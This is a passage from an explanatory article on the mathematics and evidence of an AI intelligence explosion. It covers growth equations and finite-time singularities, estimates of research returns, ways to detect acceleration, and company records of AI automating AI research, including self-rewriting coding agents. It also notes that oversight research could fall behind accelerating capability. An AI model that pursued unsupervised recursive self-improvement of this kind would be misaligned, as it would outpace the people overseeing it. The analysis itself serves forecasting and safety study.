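| 9.9 | 3.96 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

After a year the columns differ by only about 2%, less than the error in most measurements of AI progress. With exponent p, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer at p = 0.5 and 29% shorter at p = 1.5.

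At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, machines speed up their own chip research at this rate, and infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. Ray Solomonoff had described the same loop in 1985, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. After ten doublings, about a day and a half of the 4 years remains. After twenty, two minutes remain, and the machines have one minute to design, manufacture and install chips twice as fast again, a pace no chip factory could match. The example also leaves out the rising difficulty of research that Thorstad describes.

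The roboticist Hans Moravec found that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if computing speed did not double with each generation. Suppose the first generation takes two years to produce the next, and the machines of generation n are n times as fast as the first. The total time is then 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) years. This sum grows without limit, but slowly, and a thousand generations take about 15 years. If the machines of generation n are n<sup>2</sup> times as fast, infinitely many generations take only 3.3 years. Moravec eventually put the boundary between infinite and finite total time only slightly above n, at n × log n × log log n and so on. A tiny difference in how speed rises therefore determines whether the total time is finite, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely.

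Alan Chan and colleagues use a gentler version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months and infinitely many would take 19. They treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down rather than as a prediction, and they warn that shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, may slow progress.

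### Where the growth exponent comes from

Economists usually derive p from an equation for research that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, an institute needs four times as many researchers to double its speed, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve.

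With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. This changes once AI systems do the research. Suppose that A measures how efficiently they use computing power, and that C is the amount of computing power they have. Their labour is then L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

so p = 1 + λ − β if computing power stays fixed. The model explodes if λ is greater than β, which means that the growth in research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

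Researchers often report the ratio r = λ/β instead, because it is easier to estimate. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. If labour grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, r is 1.5, which can be calculated without knowing λ or β separately. Economists have tried to estimate all three quantities for software, with wide margins of error.

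The exponent p is above 1 exactly when r is, so either is enough to tell whether the model explodes, but calculating when it explodes requires p. Some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for this exponent. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has r = 1.2 and p = 1.1. A field with λ = 1.2 and β = 1 also has r = 1.2, but its p is 1.2. If both start out growing at 20% a year, the first reaches infinity after 50 years and the second after 25.

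In this model, machines become explosively more efficient, and so do more work, without becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a sharper objection. If efficiency can replace ability, then some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible, since a thousand beginners might all miss an idea that one expert would see. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it measures by the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

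Ord nevertheless thinks the efficiency model may give a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought larger gains. This argument is reasonable if the systems can already do every research task as well as a human expert. Otherwise, a thousandfold gain in efficiency might leave them waiting for people to do the rest.

### Several loops at once

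*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a single number, similar to the k of Fermi's reactor, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In the paper's model, several research organisations share improvements, which can make the whole system self-amplifying even if no organisation would be so alone. For instance, suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads on average to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's loop would die out alone, but across both laboratories each improvement leads on average to 1.1 more, so the combined loop grows.

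Secrecy therefore matters, because if the two laboratories stopped publishing, progress at both would slow even though neither had become less capable. For the same reason, an outsider who measured the feedback inside only one company could wrongly conclude that there was no danger of an explosion.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. Suppose software research and chip research each have a growth exponent of 0.8 when they benefit only from their own progress, which is too low for explosive growth. If a doubling of progress in either also speeds up research in the other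 by a factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup>, and the two advance together, the exponent rises to 1.1 and growth in both becomes explosive.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent it, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But Thorstad and other sceptics doubt that machines will quickly take over the slow parts of research, and the simulation can't settle whether they will.

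### Super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this isn't true of all growth equations. For any such equation, dividing each small gain in A by the speed of progress at that level gives the time the gain takes, and adding up these times for all levels gives the time to reach infinity. If the total is finite, the equation has a finite-time singularity.

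If dA/dt = A log A, A grows without limit but is finite at every date. The solution is A = A₀ raised to the power e<sup>t</sup>, so the number of doublings grows exponentially. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. A could follow this equation if it were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as their numbers grew, in proportion to log A. Although Kurzweil wrote about a singularity, he preferred this equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks few processes would follow it exactly, since a slight change in returns would push growth into another category.

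He considers the delay in feedback a more important reason to doubt the infinity. In the equations so far, every improvement immediately starts to produce further improvements. In practice, engineers must train, test and deploy a model before it can help build the next. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the howl likewise rises in steps, because the sound takes time to cross the room. Those steps are usually too short to hear, but a round of AI development can take months.

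If capability A grows according to dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup>, starting at 1 and with time in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If each round of development instead takes a year and adds A<sup>2</sup> to A, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With any fixed round length, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

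Ord's two conditions for a singularity are that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. He uses two extreme cases to show how separate these conditions are. In the first, A rises by only 1/n in round n, and round n takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years. This meets both conditions, so A reaches infinity in finite time. In the second, every round multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, but round n takes 1/n years. These times have an infinite sum, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

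Yet the case without a singularity grows far faster at first. Starting from A = 1, it passes 10<sup>600</sup> in little more than two years, when the case with a singularity has barely passed 3. The case with a singularity takes about a century to reach infinity, and A is still below 500 a year before then. A process that remains finite forever could therefore overwhelm people within months, so whether a growth equation contains a singularity is a poor guide to how soon events would outrun them.

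Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Replacing the current method of printing chips would take decades, and improving the first stage of a model's training takes months. An AI system might rewrite its surrounding software, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but he expects the gains from doing so to run out quickly unless the model itself improves.

He therefore expects an explosion to pass through phases. Suppose that each round improves AI by 10% and takes 10% less time than the last, starting from one year. Without a floor on generation time, AI's capability would become infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that floor after about nine years, when AI is ten times its starting level. From then on it grows by 10% a month, which more than triples it every year. Growth is again exponential, but much faster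 than at the start, and it continues until capability nears a ceiling. That ceiling may be lower than the highest intelligence that physics allows, because an explosion could first run out of suitable training data or reach the limit of its learning method.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 preprint by Li, Gao and colleagues, reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI systems help with research only after a fixed delay. Any such delay prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every delay period. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so AI that had improved a hundredfold would reach a total improvement of ten-thousandfold about half a year later. The proof doesn't cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback.

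### Infinity on one scale and not on another

Taking a logarithm can make exponential growth look linear, as it does for chess ratings. Ord adds that it can't remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without limit also rises without limit. But it can turn super-exponential growth into growth that is slower than exponential. If A grows as e raised to the power t<sup>2</sup>, its logarithm grows only as t<sup>2</sup>. Researchers who disagree about whether to use A or its logarithm may therefore disagree about whether growth is super-exponential, but not about whether it reaches infinity in finite time.

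Other changes of scale can remove the infinity. Suppose engineers measure how many tasks a machine completes, on average, for each mistake. This number is 100 at 99% reliability, 1,000 at 99.9%, and infinite at perfect reliability. If a machine stopped making mistakes next March, this measure would have a singularity then, but the machine's reliability would only reach 100%. The singularity would not have to lead to anything incomprehensible, since pocket calculators already do sums without mistakes.

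When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole in 1916, his equations had a singularity at its event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this came from his choice of coordinates and that only the singularity at the centre was real. Ord draws the same distinction for AI, between singularities that come from the choice of measure and real ones. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a popular measure that uses the length of the tasks a model can complete. Ord warns that even if that length became infinite, a model might only have become perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test, and it might still be bad at learning new skills.

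### Three faculties that help one another

Growth equations can also represent the claim that analysis, extrapolation and ethics improve one another. The following illustration comes from no published model, and its numbers are invented. Let R stand for analytical reasoning, X for extrapolation and E for ethical evaluation. All three start at 1, and each grows by 0.2 a year times the level of each of the others:

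- dR/dt = 0.2X + 0.2E
- dX/dt = 0.2R + 0.2E
- dE/dt = 0.2R + 0.2X

The three faculties stay equal, so each grows at 0.4 a year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

If ethics benefits from analysis and extrapolation but doesn't help them, the terms in E disappear from the first two equations, and those two faculties grow at 0.2 a year. Ethics grows faster at first, then settles at the same rate once it is twice as high as each of the others. All three then double every 3.5 years. An observer who saw three parallel curves might wrongly conclude that all three faculties were helping one another.

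Ethics might instead slow growth, for example because scrupulous machines turn down some research. We can model this by replacing the two terms 0.2E with −0.02E. The long-run growth rate g must then satisfy g<sup>2</sup> − 0.2g + 0.008 = 0. The larger solution is about 0.145, so all three faculties eventually double every 4.8 years.

| What ethics does to the other two | Long-run growth rate | Doubling time |
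|---|---|---|
| Helps them | 0.4 a year | 1.7 years |
| Nothing | 0.2 a year | 3.5 years |
| Slows them slightly | 0.145 a year | 4.8 years |

The braking effect is a tenth as strong as the helping effect, but it matters because ethics grows to nearly three times the level of the other two. If the braking coefficient were more negative than −0.025, analysis and extrapolation would eventually stop growing and fall back to zero. This is absurd, because declining to do research doesn't make people forget what they already know, and it shows how crude the equations are.

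Growth is exponential here only because each faculty's yearly gain is set to 0.2 times the combined level of the other two. If each faculty's percentage growth rate were set that way instead, all three would reach infinity after two and a half years. If each faculty's yearly gain were 0.2 times the sum of the square roots of the other two levels, they would grow only ninefold in ten years, compared with about 55-fold in the exponential case. The faculties help one another in all three cases, so mutual help can't by itself support the claim that they grow exponentially.

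The largest assumption is that ethical evaluation can be measured on a numerical scale. Without an agreed unit, nobody can estimate the coefficients in the equations. If the natural measure is the share of moral questions answered correctly, ethics cannot rise above 100%. Once it reached that ceiling, it could add only a fixed amount to the other two variables each year, and their growth rate would fall back towards 0.2.

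Li and colleagues model a related brake, in which some of the AI workforce moves from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety. Their example uses central estimates from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Moving a constant share of the workforce only delays the explosion, and moving half makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. Growth becomes exponential instead of explosive only if the share keeps rising, to 47% when capability is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's. Scruples can therefore prevent an explosion in this model only if they strengthen as capability grows. Even that may not be enough for safety, because in one of their examples growth is no longer explosive but research on oversight still falls further behind.

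### Dating and detecting an explosion

Observers of a real AI industry wouldn't know which equation it followed. Ord argues that, without strong assumptions about the equation's form, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Progress might follow dA/dt = A<sup>2</sup> until capability had risen a hundredfold, then stall for lack of data. Or the exponent might stay at 0.8 for years, then rise once AI systems learned to do a task that had been slowing progress. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, including the part not yet observed. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, especially if the exponent is close to 1 and the measurements are rough.

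Li and colleagues ask how much an observer who knew the equation could infer. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments. Each raises capability by the same percentage and makes the next one likely to arrive sooner. They call this a "Good process", after I. J. Good. Whether the process explodes still depends only on whether r is above 1, but chance turns the single explosion date into a range of possible dates.

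The figures are meant to illustrate the mathematics, not to forecast AI development. They assume an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months and the same λ and β as before, so p is 1.39. A λ above 1 is doubtful, because it means doubling the research workforce more than doubles its output, whereas Jones expected output to less than double because some work would be duplicated.

The date of the explosion is fairly predictable if each improvement is small. With improvements of 1%, the explosion comes after 16.7 months on average and has a 90% chance of coming between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The date varies more when it depends on a few large breakthroughs than on many small ones, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in a thousand.

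The relative uncertainty in the forecast doesn't shrink as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, an observer who expects 19 months to remain has a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months, and one who expects 1.9 months to remain has a range of 0.97 to 3.19 months. Each improvement speeds up the rest of the process without otherwise changing it, so the expected wait and the range around it shrink by the same factor. This isn't an event horizon, because the forecast becomes steadily more exact when measured in days, although people also have less time to use it.

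Li and colleagues apply this to a response that takes twelve months to prepare. To have a 95% chance of finishing in time, people must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so even if they started immediately, their chance would be below 95%.

All this assumes that the observer knows an explosion is under way. To find out, the observer can record when each improvement arrives and test whether they are coming at a steady rate, as in exponential growth, or ever faster. Li and colleagues show that the number of improvements the observer needs to see is approximately

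n = (12z<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup> / ℓ<sup>2/3</sup>

where z depends on the risk of error the observer will accept and ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next. For improvements of size h, ℓ = (p − 1) × log(1 + h), using natural logarithms.

Take improvements of 5% and a 5% risk of error in either direction, for which z is 1.645.

1. The logarithm of 1.05 is 0.0488. Multiplied by 0.39, it gives ℓ = 0.0190, so each improvement raises the arrival rate by about 1.9%.
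2. Twelve times 1.645<sup>2</sup> is 32.5, and its cube root is 3.19.
3. Dividing 3.19 by 0.0190<sup>2/3</sup>, which is about 0.0713, gives about 45 improvements.

At first an improvement arrives about every ten days. The expected waits get shorter and add up to 16.8 months. The first 45 waits take 9.7 months, so the observer recognises the explosion with about seven months left. The formula is an approximation that works best for small improvements. It gives 129 for improvements of 1% and 29 for improvements of 10%, where exact calculation gives 130 and 30, so the exact number for 5% is probably 46.

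| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until detection | Expected months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | about 45 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Smaller improvements give more warning because the observer sees more of them before the end. The number grows only slowly as improvements get smaller. After n improvements, the arrival rate has changed n times, so later improvements provide much more evidence than early ones, and the total evidence grows roughly as the cube of n.

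A real observer would do worse than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the observer knows the original arrival rate, knows how much each improvement would speed up the next if there were an explosion, and sees every improvement as soon as it happens. It also assumes that the acceleration began at the start of the record. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 5% example, that is about 71 improvements, arriving over about 12.5 of the expected 16.8 months. If the observer had no idea how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements would guarantee detection, because an explosion can begin arbitrarily close to steady growth.

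It's also hard to say what counts as one improvement. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The number of manuscripts fell to 719 a day later because of a sign error. Counting manuscripts would give about twice as many ideas as counting families, and neither count would show how many of those ideas made the next model better. Generation times are easier to define, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report theirs, particularly for the main stages of training. A literal singularity would be ruled out for as long as those times stayed level, but capability could still grow fast enough to be dangerous.

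## Experiments and company records on AI that improves AI

The growth equations require measurements of how much of the work of building AI systems those systems can already do, and of how much each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers and AI companies have gathered plenty of evidence on the first, but there is less on the second, and it is mostly indirect.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

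In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody managed to build a practical one, because programmers can almost never prove this about a complicated system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

The experiment started with a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The model stayed frozen, so the agent could rewrite only the software around it. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few descendants. That agent analysed records of its own attempts at a coding test, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The copy then took the test and joined the archive if it could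 still edit code. Low scorers stayed in the archive too, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a better one possible later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made the same practical improvements, such as replacing particular lines of a file instead of the whole file, or attempting a problem several times and choosing the best answer.

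Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent stayed fixed and made all the modifications. Its descendants improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence of a feedback loop, because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at modifying agents. The improved software also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5% on SWE-bench with it, compared with 19% with the original software.

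The experiment doesn't show where the gains level off. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in fees, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have achieved more. A limit seems likely, though, because the language model's skill was fixed and would eventually hold the agents back, even with better tools. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing which of them to modify next.

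The best agent's scores are probably too high, because the highest of 80 noisy scores is usually partly luck. The best agent scored 38% on a sample of 50 Polyglot exercises but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain was nearly a third smaller on the full set.

Later systems leave fewer parts fixed. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to develop by measuring how productive each agent's whole line of descendants is. Another system, Hyperagents, can modify its own procedure for making modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes gains in several fields to this approach.

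### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

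Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code that trains the largest models is already closer to fully optimized, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing one model with the next, and by that standard the progress is striking. The task is also ideal for a machine, because the goal never changes and timing the code shows whether each attempt worked. Claude agents have likewise outscored human researchers on an AI safety problem that had a numerical score.

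Much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two committees, they found that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A company could also submit dozens of AI-written papers and publicise only the one that was accepted.

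One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional credit for running experiments, and internet access. The researchers scored the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1.

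The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Their judgment was much worse. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism and received much of what the human experts later raised. But they added caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

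Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But both graders were confident in rejecting the papers, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that system failed in similar ways. Stronger models have come out since, but the experiment still shows that an AI system can carry out every step of a research project without being able to identify which steps are worth taking.

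### Predicting which experiments will work

In some situations, AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. The paper cites a 2025 study in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better in tests. On language-processing ideas, a model trained for the task chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On the full set of pairs, which covered more fields, the model chose correctly 77% of the time.

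The experts did no better than chance, so they were not hard to beat. General-purpose models without the special training also did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues' system was 63.6% accurate on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a laboratory needs.

Anthropic tested a related skill, choosing what to do next during an investigation. It found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%.

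These moments were chosen because the researcher had gone wrong, which made the researcher's choice easier to beat. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% compares models on the same moments, so it still suggests that Claude's research judgment is improving, but not that it has overtaken that of Anthropic's researchers.

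Forecasting tournaments test extrapolation outside the laboratory, on questions about events such as elections, price changes and wars. They often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a tournament called ForecastBench, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, and 0.101 for the best language model. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. A system that gets better at these tournaments would not necessarily get better at predicting AI experiments, or the reverse. Wen and colleagues' model needed special training to beat experts at a task that general-purpose models could not do at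 all.

None of these studies tested whether better predictions speed up research. To find out, a laboratory could give predictions to half its teams, chosen at random, and see which half made more progress. The possible gain depends on how the laboratory uses the predictions. If it can test only one idea from each pair, a predictor that is right 77% of the time will pick the better idea about one and a half times as often as random choice would, and a perfect predictor only twice as often. The gain from picking the best of a thousand ideas could be far larger, but that is much harder to do.

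### What the companies count

AI researchers already use AI every day, so the feedback loop might have begun. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes two views. Some observers see the early stages of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see ordinary tools, like a spreadsheet that replaces paper. Company records show how widely researchers use AI, but most of them measure activity rather than progress.

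Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records.

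An index of 26% could mean a research speedup above or below 26%, depending on whether Claude replaced people's work or added to it. If Claude took over 26% of people's work and supervising it took no time, the same staff could finish about 35% more projects, even without counting Claude's help on the rest. If Claude did only work that nobody would otherwise have done, the original projects would go no faster. Claude probably does both kinds of work. As an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, Anthropic cites more than 800 fixes that Claude made to a class of software errors in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years.

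Other figures from Anthropic have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is too high as well, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, which tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't make people better at estimating the time saved.

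OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Three agents that spend all day on approaches that fail still count as three workdays. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown considerably too.

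OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In October 2026, Li and colleagues warned that none of OpenAI's indicators estimates research labour or r, the returns to research, so nobody can put them into the growth equations.

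In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Like the company's other figures, this is a self-assessment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, which might allow them to check its findings.

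### Estimating the returns to research

Economists estimate the returns to research, r, by comparing how fast the research effort in a field grew with how fast its results improved. The loop can accelerate only if r exceeds 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. The usual measure of results is how much less computing power it takes to train a system to a given level.

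The estimate of r depends heavily on which researchers the economist counts. Suppose a field's efficiency grows fourfold while its number of researchers doubles. Efficiency has doubled twice and research effort once, so r is 2. But if the field also borrowed ideas from a neighbouring field, and the combined number of researchers in both grew fourfold, then r is only 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third excludes values below 1, at which progress would fade.

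Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get the λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 that Li and colleagues borrowed. These values give an r of about 1.39. If r stayed there and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, co-wrote the paper, as did senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their standing doesn't make the estimate of r more precise, because it rests on Ho and Whitfill's data.

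A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because duplicated work should keep it at or below 1. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues don't explain why λ is so high. The effect might be real, since researchers share tools and a larger field can support more specialists. It seems less likely to apply to AI copies, which may all think of the same idea at once.

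A more likely explanation is that λ includes the effect of something other than researchers, such as computing power. Suppose doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and quadrupling computing power makes it 1.75 times as fast. If the two always happened together, progress would become about 2.6 times as fast each time, and someone who counted only the researchers would calculate a λ of 1.4. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this type of error in estimates of r. Computing power and software improved together, and some software improvements work well only with a lot of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones.

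The effect of an error in λ depends on whether β is wrong too. If λ is really 1 and β is still 1.01, r falls just below 1 and there is no explosion. But the data may determine the ratio of the two numbers more accurately than either number alone. If both are too high by the same proportion, r is still 1.39, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. The high λ is therefore a reason to doubt the estimate of r, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

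Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training and to the tools it uses. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, which the example of Alec Radford and the students makes doubtful. Existing estimates are based on training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. Finally, economists have mostly checked these equations against fields that grew by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

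### Scarce computing power and slow tasks

Full automation would produce an enormous workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's daily output would be the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, and they assume that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

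Those researchers would have to share the chips that run experiments. According to work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that Chan and colleagues cite, software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If a trustworthy experiment needs 1% of the computing power of the largest run, a company can run only a hundred experiments with the computing power used for that run. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the large run by the same factor, and the company will use the savings to train a more powerful model that needs larger experiments.

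Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some features of a large model from very small ones, and better methods might let them predict more. This is perhaps the most important way extrapolation could help the loop, because a laboratory that could trust small experiments would need far fewer large ones.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power is already scarce. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, researchers used 59% less computing power for one type of training on Astra-class models and 17% more for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but the record doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, and people usually find some use for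 spare computing power.

Some tasks may be hard to automate or may take a long time. The largest training runs can last three months or more. Anthropic found that once Claude wrote most of the code, human review became a bottleneck. It has since introduced an automated reviewer, which it says would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So people can speed up some bottlenecks once they notice them, as Davidson and colleagues' model requires. But Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will remain.

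Data could run short too. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that work. AI research is fairly well suited to this approach because agents can test a change and see the result. Biology is less suited to it because testing a change may require waiting for cells to grow.

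### Whether progress is speeding up

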